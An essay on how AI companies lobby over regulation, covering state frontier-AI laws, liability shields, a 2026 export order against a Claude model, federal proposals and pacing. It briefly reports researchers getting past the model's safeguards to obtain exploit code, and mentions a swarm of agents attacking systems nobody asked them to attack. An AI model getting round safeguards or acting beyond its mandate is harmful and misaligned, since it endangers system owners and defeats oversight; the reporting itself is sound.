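Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had been warning since 2018 of a commercial race to the bottom, and he wanted the law to set "a floor of responsibility that supports healthy market competition", as WinBuzz quotes him. In 2019 he said Microsoft had refused to supply a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. A less scrupulous vendor could have taken that contract. The Washington law let an agency and its supplier answer critics by pointing to warrants, tests and human review, and it kept careless competitors from winning sales by skipping them. The testing clause probably also suited Microsoft because Microsoft had already submitted its software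 to the federal government's public accuracy tests and Amazon had not.

The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted a moratorium and objected that a law like this would legitimize face surveillance and help it spread. The law was more permissive than a ban, but in most of the state, which had no ban, it restricted agencies that could previously have used the technology without telling anyone.

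Even after the law passed, Microsoft said it wouldn't sell facial recognition to American police departments until Congress passed a national law. It announced this in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. King County, where Microsoft has its headquarters, barred its own agencies from using the technology in 2021.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a US Senate committee that government should license the most powerful AI models. A month later Time magazine reported, based on documents it had obtained through freedom-of-information requests, that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act, a broad law that puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In a paper it sent to European officials in September 2022, OpenAI had objected to wording that could have made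 general-purpose models high-risk by default. It argued that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although a customer could put it to a high-risk use.

OpenAI's position would have left more of the compliance work to its customers, such as a company that builds a hiring tool on its model. A reasonable argument for this is that a developer can't foresee every use. But the customer can't see how the developer trained the model, so it can't do all of the work either. The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped the default classification and gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties.

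The charge of hypocrisy is a little too strong, because OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony and before it released ChatGPT. But Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, and took this back within days. It was hard to tell from his general support for regulation which clauses his company would accept.

### SB 1047 and enforcement before harm

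California's SB 1047 (2024) would have been the first American law to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to test those models for catastrophic risks. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, build a way to shut the model down, undergo a yearly audit and report safety incidents to the attorney general (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*).

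Much of the argument was about when the state could act. An early version of the bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer for negligence even if nothing had gone wrong, and would have created a state agency to issue guidance on safety practices. Under that version, the state could have sued a company as soon as it released a model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the state could act only after harm, it would have to wait for an attack, and a court would then decide whether the company's precautions had been reasonable.

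Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, preferred to rely mainly on liability after harm occurs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told KQED that the field was moving so fast that precise tests would quickly go out of date. Liability would let the company choose its own precautions and give it a reason to choose well. But a company has little to fear from damages beyond what it owns, a weakness also present in the *Duke Power* case.

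The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted much of Anthropic's criticism. He removed the new agency, narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. On August 21, 2024, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* reports that he welcomed the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its safety plan, but was uneasy that the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a company before any harm occurred.

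OpenAI opposed the amended bill, arguing that Congress should regulate AI, that state laws would create a patchwork and that companies would leave California. Wiener answered that leaving wouldn't help, since the bill covered any company that served Californians. Meta, the startup investor Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, partly because they thought its liability rules would hurt small developers. Supporters of open-source AI objected that a developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

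Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, criticizing its focus on the largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both objected to the bill. Anthropic named the clauses it wanted changed and softened its position after the legislature changed them, while OpenAI mainly wanted Congress to act instead.

### Three states, one template

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out SB 1047's most controversial provision, liability for catastrophic harm, as *SB 53 might actually pass* pointed out in the AI newsletter Transformer. Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws use the same core template and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

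A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Illinois defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The developer also has to summarize its risk assessments with each new model and report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois.

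The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how the thresholds protect small companies. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 1047's cost threshold for such models was $100 million, but more companies will exceed the computing threshold as computing gets cheaper. A second threshold therefore protects startups more, because the main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Below that, a developer of a frontier model still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but it doesn't need a framework or an audit.

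New York's legislature had also wanted the RAISE Act to require audits. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's wording, Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported. The audit requirement was dropped after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A political committee with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile announced that it would campaign against the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress.

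Illinois restored the audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside firm every year to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't tie the fee to the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. Opponents included TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, and the American Innovators Network, which is backed by Andreessen Horowitz. TechNet's representative objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

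### Turning company practice into law

When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Anthropic published a safety policy and long reports on its models, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. OpenAI followed the same pattern when it supported a California bill on children and chatbots. In a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), it said the bill builds on safety measures it had long supported.

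An endorsement of this kind costs little for a company that already publishes a framework. The company takes on some extra legal work and the risk of a small fine. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. At that rate it takes in $3 million in about half an hour.

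A rule that costs a company little can still hurt its competitors if it costs them a lot, as the carbon cap that Alcoa supported would have done to Noranda. But these laws seem to add very little cost for a large developer that had published less. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with the California law by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. If xAI can comply so easily, Anthropic can't have gained much of an advantage over it.

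Anthropic gave another reason, which fits the text better. It said that competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that a legal duty would stop them from gaining by it. Anthropic was asking for the same restraint on everyone, but the restraint is loose. Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company may rewrite the framework to promise less if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

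Audits are a more serious concession than publishing documents because they add a new cost. If the audit and the staff to support it cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer that has just reached $500 million, and about 0.01 percent for Anthropic. The burden would still be heavier for the smaller companies the law covers, but 1 percent wouldn't keep a growing company out of the market.

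It is less clear how much the audits will reveal. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being easy on the companies that pay them, and Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules against this. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Rewind 93.5 reported that late amendments addressed concerns, including Anthropic's, by clarifying auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information. Those changes could improve the audits or only make them more comfortable for the companies.

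### Shields from liability

The two companies disagreed more sharply over liability. In April 2026 OpenAI backed a different bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). As introduced, the bill would not hold a developer liable for a "critical harm" unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly. It defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention.

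In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until releasing the model, and publish a report summarizing its risk assessments. The bill didn't require the developer to keep following the protocol after release. A company with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety code for general-purpose models, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models.

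OpenAI had already done much of this. In August 2025 its head of global affairs had asked Newsom to let developers satisfy California's rules by the same two routes. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the letter making that request, states that OpenAI intended to sign the European code and was working with the federal government on evaluations. Those routes would have replaced one set of safety duties with another in California, whereas in Illinois they would have protected a company from lawsuits over a mass-casualty event.

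Lawyers criticized the bill's standard of fault. Developers can normally be liable for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A company that carelessly misread a test showing its model could help design a pathogen would probably be negligent, but might well not be reckless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill set the bar "very low" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil of Touro University called it "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in exchange for very weak requirements.

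The threshold also shielded developers from liability for larger harms but not smaller ones. A developer whose carelessness contributed to a chemical attack that injured 99 people could have faced ordinary lawsuits, but with one more victim it would have been immune. The bill provided no compensation for victims, whereas the nuclear law of 1957 at least gave them a fund.

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". This is some evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic had signed the European code too and would have qualified for the same protection. But opposing the bill wasn't a great sacrifice, because experts already thought it was unlikely to pass and opposing it made Anthropic look more responsible than its main competitor.

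OpenAI said it supported SB 3444 partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The company changed course in May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that it did not support the safe harbor. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because of the bill's approach to safety and had been silent on liability, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. But the sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Her explanation also fits the bill's text badly. The safety protocol and the report were conditions for getting the safe harbor, so without it a developer would have had almost no reason to meet them.

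OpenAI endorsed SB 315 at about the same time, and SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22. SB 315 does not limit anyone's liability. It doesn't let private citizens sue over violations of the Act, but it does not affect their rights under other laws. An earlier version of SB 315, SB 3261, would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic had supported that version, but the final law omits the liability clause.

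California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was more demanding and closer to a real safe harbor, because a developer would have had to satisfy an outsider. The attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. But the certifiers would have competed for developers' business, which is the problem Bullock sees in the Illinois audits, and under SB 813 a lenient certifier could also have weakened a victim's case in court. The bill, promoted mainly by the nonprofit Fathom rather than a leading developer, didn't pass that year.

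### What insurers will cover

A liability shield would open a market if developers couldn't sell without one. Insurers' willingness to cover the risk is a useful check on this, as it was for nuclear power.

Some insurers are pulling back from covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but were more afraid of a mistake in one widely used model causing thousands of losses at once.

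Other insurers see a market for AI cover. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering cover through underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The largest developers have more difficulty getting insured. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

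The shortage of insurance looks a lot like the nuclear industry's in 1956. Some utilities threatened then to wait for a solution, but AI developers kept releasing models, and in May 2026 investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $900 billion, with no liability shield in place. Fear of lawsuits may still slow some sales. A hospital whose insurer excludes AI, for example, could reasonably hesitate to use a chatbot with patients. SB 3444 would not have removed that obstacle, because the hospital's concern is ordinary malpractice and the bill would have protected the developer from claims over mass casualties.

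### How the AI bills do on the six tests

OpenAI's positions moved much more than Anthropic's did:

| Bill | Main content | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, audits, liability, some enforcement before harm | Opposed | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Veto |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Public frameworks and incident reports | Asked to comply by other routes | Endorsed | Law |
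| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Much the same as SB 53 after amendment | Welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | Law |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Liability shield | Supported, then rejected the shield | Opposed | Stalled |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | SB 53's duties plus yearly audits | Endorsed | Endorsed | Law |

Microsoft could best claim that it already faced a legal obstacle, since some cities had banned government use of facial recognition, although Washington State had not. No law stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from selling a model before SB 53. A patchwork of differing state laws was a real concern, but mostly a future one, and the three states' common template reduces it. Lawmakers estimate that those states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could set "a de facto national direction of travel".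 SB 315 also stops Illinois cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so developers got a small amount of preemption along with their new duties.

The transparency laws barely affect entry, and if anything they favor newcomers. They exempt startups from the main duties until their revenue reaches $500 million, whereas the tobacco law favored products already on sale. The liability shield was also open to small developers, but every frontier developer had to meet the same conditions, and large companies had more to lose in a lawsuit.

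Small companies were divided. The chief executive of Elicit, a small company that sells an AI research tool, praised SB 53 in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many startups, has usually opposed such laws. Opposition from a startup investor would normally suggest that a law protects incumbents, but most of the startups it invests in are exempt. The firm may be more worried about future laws than about SB 53, and advocates are already discussing accredited auditors and mandatory tests of the models themselves.

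The companies' record on costly duties improved in 2026. SB 53 had required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, but SB 315 requires audits that New York's lawmakers had dropped under industry pressure. Transformer believes SB 315 was the first state bill with audits that OpenAI had endorsed. Both companies also supported the binding text. OpenAI's reversal on SB 3444 is harder to interpret, because it came after a public outcry and when the bill was already in trouble. The company may have changed its mind about liability, or it may only have decided that it didn't want to be seen asking for a liability shield.

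Almost no evidence is available yet on entry and prices. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the most informative result so far is xAI's thin framework. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028.

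## AI developers and federal law in 2026

Unlike drone companies, which needed a federal rule before they could fly for pay, AI developers could release a model without anyone's permission. In Senate testimony in May 2023, Sam Altman nevertheless proposed that a new agency license models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. He added that the rules shouldn't slow down startups or open-source projects below that level. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

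The license Altman proposed would have created a new legal obstacle. In June 2026 the government created one without a new law by using its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its newest model three days after release.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 came with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests if they look like part of a cyberattack.

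On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

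The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order did not keep anyone from obtaining dangerous capabilities.

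Nobody outside the government knew for certain which law the order rested on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular customers in China, but this one covered all foreigners worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of export controls in this way.

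The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

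That explanation did not help other developers work out whether they could release their own models. Every safeguard in the industry has some weakness, and Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime with no due process for the company. Some observers also suspected that the administration had singled out Anthropic, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. AI developers are in a similar position to the crypto exchanges, which had to infer the law from the SEC's lawsuits.

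The market stayed open despite real doubt. Anthropic had its models back within three weeks, and investors bought its shares in a record-breaking stock market debut that November.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in June

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on June 2, ten days before the order. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, goes through it clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The main requests were these:

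- Congress would turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law, and then preempt state laws on the same risks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate frontier models before release.
- Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year.
- Developers would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor.

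The evaluation is limited because CAISI could not block a release. If it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. With a 30-day deadline and 45 days of tests, for example, the developer could release the model with a third of the testing unfinished. The easiest way for an opponent of testing to weaken the law would be to keep CAISI short of staff.

Khan's main worry is that state laws could disappear years before the federal law replacing them works. Congress can end state laws with one sentence in a bill, but no agreed method yet exists for measuring loss of control over an AI system or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop those methods later, together with the companies it measures.

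Anthropic asked for more. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, explained that the company had previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed early law might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. He thought Mythos's hacking ability had settled the question. He now wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft, with mandatory outside testing for four risks:

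1. cyberattacks
2. biological weapons
3. loss of control of AI systems
4. automated research that could make the other three worse

The government could block or reverse the release if the results were unacceptable. Amodei also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favoritism, two days before his company received the export order.

Anthropic asked that officials be given the power to block models before the company received the order, so it can't have been trying to escape that order. After June 12, the request also served Anthropic's interests in a new way, because a statute that lets officials block a model also limits when they can do so. In its response to the order, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to stop unsafe releases, through a process "grounded in technical facts".

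The accompanying legislative framework, Anthropic (2026), covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder. Officials would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a developer couldn't choose the most lenient one. This addresses Bullock's worry about friendly auditors better than anything in the Illinois law. Anthropic would accept federal preemption of state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

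The Fable episode also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to begin drafting a common scale for "jailbreaks", the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the Fable technique would score low on the first measure. Officials had no such scale in June, and one would give developers some legal certainty, but the companies whose releases depend on the scores would be writing it.

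### The Great American AI Act

By then, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act but hadn't formally introduced it. Trahan, who had wanted more oversight, accepted the preemption of state AI laws that Obernolte had long wanted, and he agreed to real federal duties in exchange.

The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year and make it more like a regulator. Frontier developers would publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as California already requires. Independent organizations with a federal license would regularly judge whether each developer's precautions are adequate.

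In return, for three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as what happens before deployment, including training the model, adjusting it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud.

Bullock calls this the best federal framework anyone has proposed, mainly because it includes the power to write detailed rules. Commerce could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and CAISI could revoke a lenient auditor's license, which would address the weaknesses he sees in the state laws. He also argues that if AI becomes a serious national security problem, only the federal government will be able to handle it, and that it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months.

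Bullock still thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written, mostly because it would preempt state laws. Courts would probably look at what a state law does and not only at what it is called. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which the state had no power to do. By the same reasoning, a state law on how chatbots talk to children could be preempted if a company could comply only by training its model differently. Bullock expects the draft to override parts of Texas, Colorado and California law that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

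He worries even more about the future state laws that preemption would block. The three states' frontier laws were meant as a foundation, and states would be unable to build on them in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more dangerous. He also sees a gap in the federal half of the bargain, because CAISI could punish a company for not hiring an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring what the auditor told it.

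Bullock proposes a one-for-one trade, in which Congress displaces only the state laws on catastrophic risk that the new federal regime replaces. His proposal is persuasive, and it also helps us interpret developers' requests. A company that only wants to avoid three sets of paperwork should be satisfied with this trade, so one that holds out for broader preemption wants something else, probably protection from laws nobody has written yet.

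### The draft that leaked and the plan that followed

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that this version would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to be imminent, and officials would have to prove it in court. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a license and would override some state laws.

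An airplane manufacturer has to satisfy the aviation regulator before anyone boards, so when the evidence is unclear, the plane stays on the ground. Under the leaked bill, an AI model could be released even if the evidence were unclear. The imminence requirement makes this worse. A test might show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but officials would struggle to show that anybody was about to do so, and by the time they could, it might be too late to stop them.

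Critics called the proposal autocratic and accused the company of choosing an acceptable number of deaths, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The accusation is a little unfair, since Illinois uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk and any law of this kind needs a threshold. Safety advocates complained, with more reason, that the bill was weaker than the one already before Congress.

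Anthropic's explanation changed. A spokesperson first said the document contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company then conceded that the wording on state law was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he hadn't read it. This may well be true, but lobbyists, not chief executives, usually negotiate the wording of bills, so the team's draft is at least as good a guide as his essays to what Anthropic would have accepted.

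On November 30 Amodei published a new plan that was stricter than the leaked bill on nearly every point. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed organizations would test every frontier model. Officials could block a public release, and also training or use inside the company.
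- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

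The proposals differ most on whether anyone could say no to a developer:

| Proposal | Outside testing | Power to stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | By CAISI before release, plus yearly audits | None | Preempted on the same risks |
| Anthropic's framework, June | By an agency or approved organization | Yes, for four risks | Preempted only by an equally strict federal law |
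| Great American AI Act, draft | By licensed auditors | No clear power | Preempted for three years if they regulate development |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | By unlicensed evaluators | Only in court, for imminent catastrophe | Partly overridden |
| Amodei's plan, November | By an agency or licensed organization | Yes, including internal training and use | Mostly free to go further |

### Can companies slow down on their own?

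The speed limit goes back to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay which argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. Amodei's reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, and a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a common pacing agreement that outsiders could verify.

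David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He has also pointed out that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down.

Sacks is right that no law forces a company to train its next model this month, and Anthropic has shown that a company can wait. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

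Amodei answers that one company can delay only so long on its own. He called six weeks a substantial delay when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. At least one competitor wasn't waiting. The day before he announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest jump in its models.

The gap between what Anthropic does and what it proposes supports the same conclusion. It proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may work on its successors, but has adopted a wait of only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. If a company produces a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of research for about 8 percent of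 the time, while a 75-day wait, the midpoint of the proposed range, does so for about 42 percent. A company is unlikely to accept the longer wait voluntarily while its competitors carry on.

However, the evidence for the size of the sacrifice is mostly Amodei's word. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, so investors didn't obviously expect a delay to ruin the company. One morning's trading is poor evidence, and other news may have moved the price, but the rise doesn't suggest that 14 days was the most Anthropic could bear.

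Amodei made a different and stronger argument for a mandate when he wrote that even if most companies behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. This would be true even if slowing down cost nothing, because a careless company still wouldn't wait, and that company is the reason to have a rule. Sacks's observation that companies are free to restrain themselves doesn't answer this argument, because that freedom doesn't let them restrain others.

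#### Would antitrust law stop an agreement?

The companies could also try to agree among themselves. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He has a point, since the Sherman Act prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, which is close to what AI developers would have to argue.

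There is also a good reason for the law to restrict agreements between competitors on the pace of a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, an agreement that left the public breathing more polluted air.

Antitrust law restricts only some kinds of cooperation among AI developers. Competitors may lobby together for a law, and each may slow down on its own and let outsiders confirm it. They can usually share safety research, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. The main legal risk comes from rivals agreeing not to train or release models before a certain date, which is the commitment Amodei considers most useful.

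Congress could remove the antitrust risk with a narrow exemption. This would burden companies less than a statutory limit on the pace of AI development, but it would let them decide in private how much to restrict their output. As Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz showed, producers can all profit from a restraint that none would adopt alone. Under such a restraint, AI developers would spend less on training and earn money from each model for longer. Any common limit would probably be safer if officials set it in public.

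#### Who would lose from a speed limit?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A rule that preserves the gaps between companies is less of a threat to the company in the lead.

Whether the waiting period would work like that depends on what a new model is compared with, which nobody has defined. Amodei would apply the wait to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If the comparison is with the best model in the industry, the leader has to wait, and its rivals can catch up in the meantime. If it is with the company's own previous model, all companies wait equally and their ranking stays the same. The first version would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, at least while it was ahead. A cap on the whole industry's progress would be harder to defend on competition grounds, because a newcomer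 overtakes the leaders by improving faster than they do.

Amodei also wants stronger controls on selling chips to China, a block on China's remote use of data centers, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's. These measures have received less attention than the rest of the plan, although they most clearly burden competitors. There are serious security reasons for all three, and a slowdown limited to democratic countries would make little sense without them, but they would also protect Anthropic from its cheapest competitors.

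### Thresholds, money and the charge of capture

Critics of AI regulation often say that safety rules are a way for big laboratories to shut out small ones. Developers usually respond by proposing a threshold below which companies are exempt. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* already exempted startups in 2025. Under the June framework, a company could train a very large model and have no obligations as long as both its revenue and its research spending stayed below the limits. The research test is there to cover a rich laboratory that has a dangerous model but no product. It also means that a well-funded challenger could come under the law before it earned any revenue.

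The thresholds protect companies only while they are small. Khan compares the duties to a tollbooth that a startup reaches when it enters the top tier, and notes that OpenAI's blueprint doesn't specify where that tier begins or who pays. Waiting for test results may be a bigger problem than the money, because a company with one product has nothing else to sell in the meantime, while OpenAI or Google can keep selling last year's model.

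Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, have a stronger complaint. Anthropic can withdraw a model from its own servers, as it did on June 12, but nobody can recall files that thousands of people have copied. A law that lets officials reverse a release is therefore much easier for a closed developer to comply with. A cautious regulator would probably demand more proof from an open-weight developer before release. That would be reasonable, because a mistake would be permanent, but it would also help Anthropic and OpenAI.

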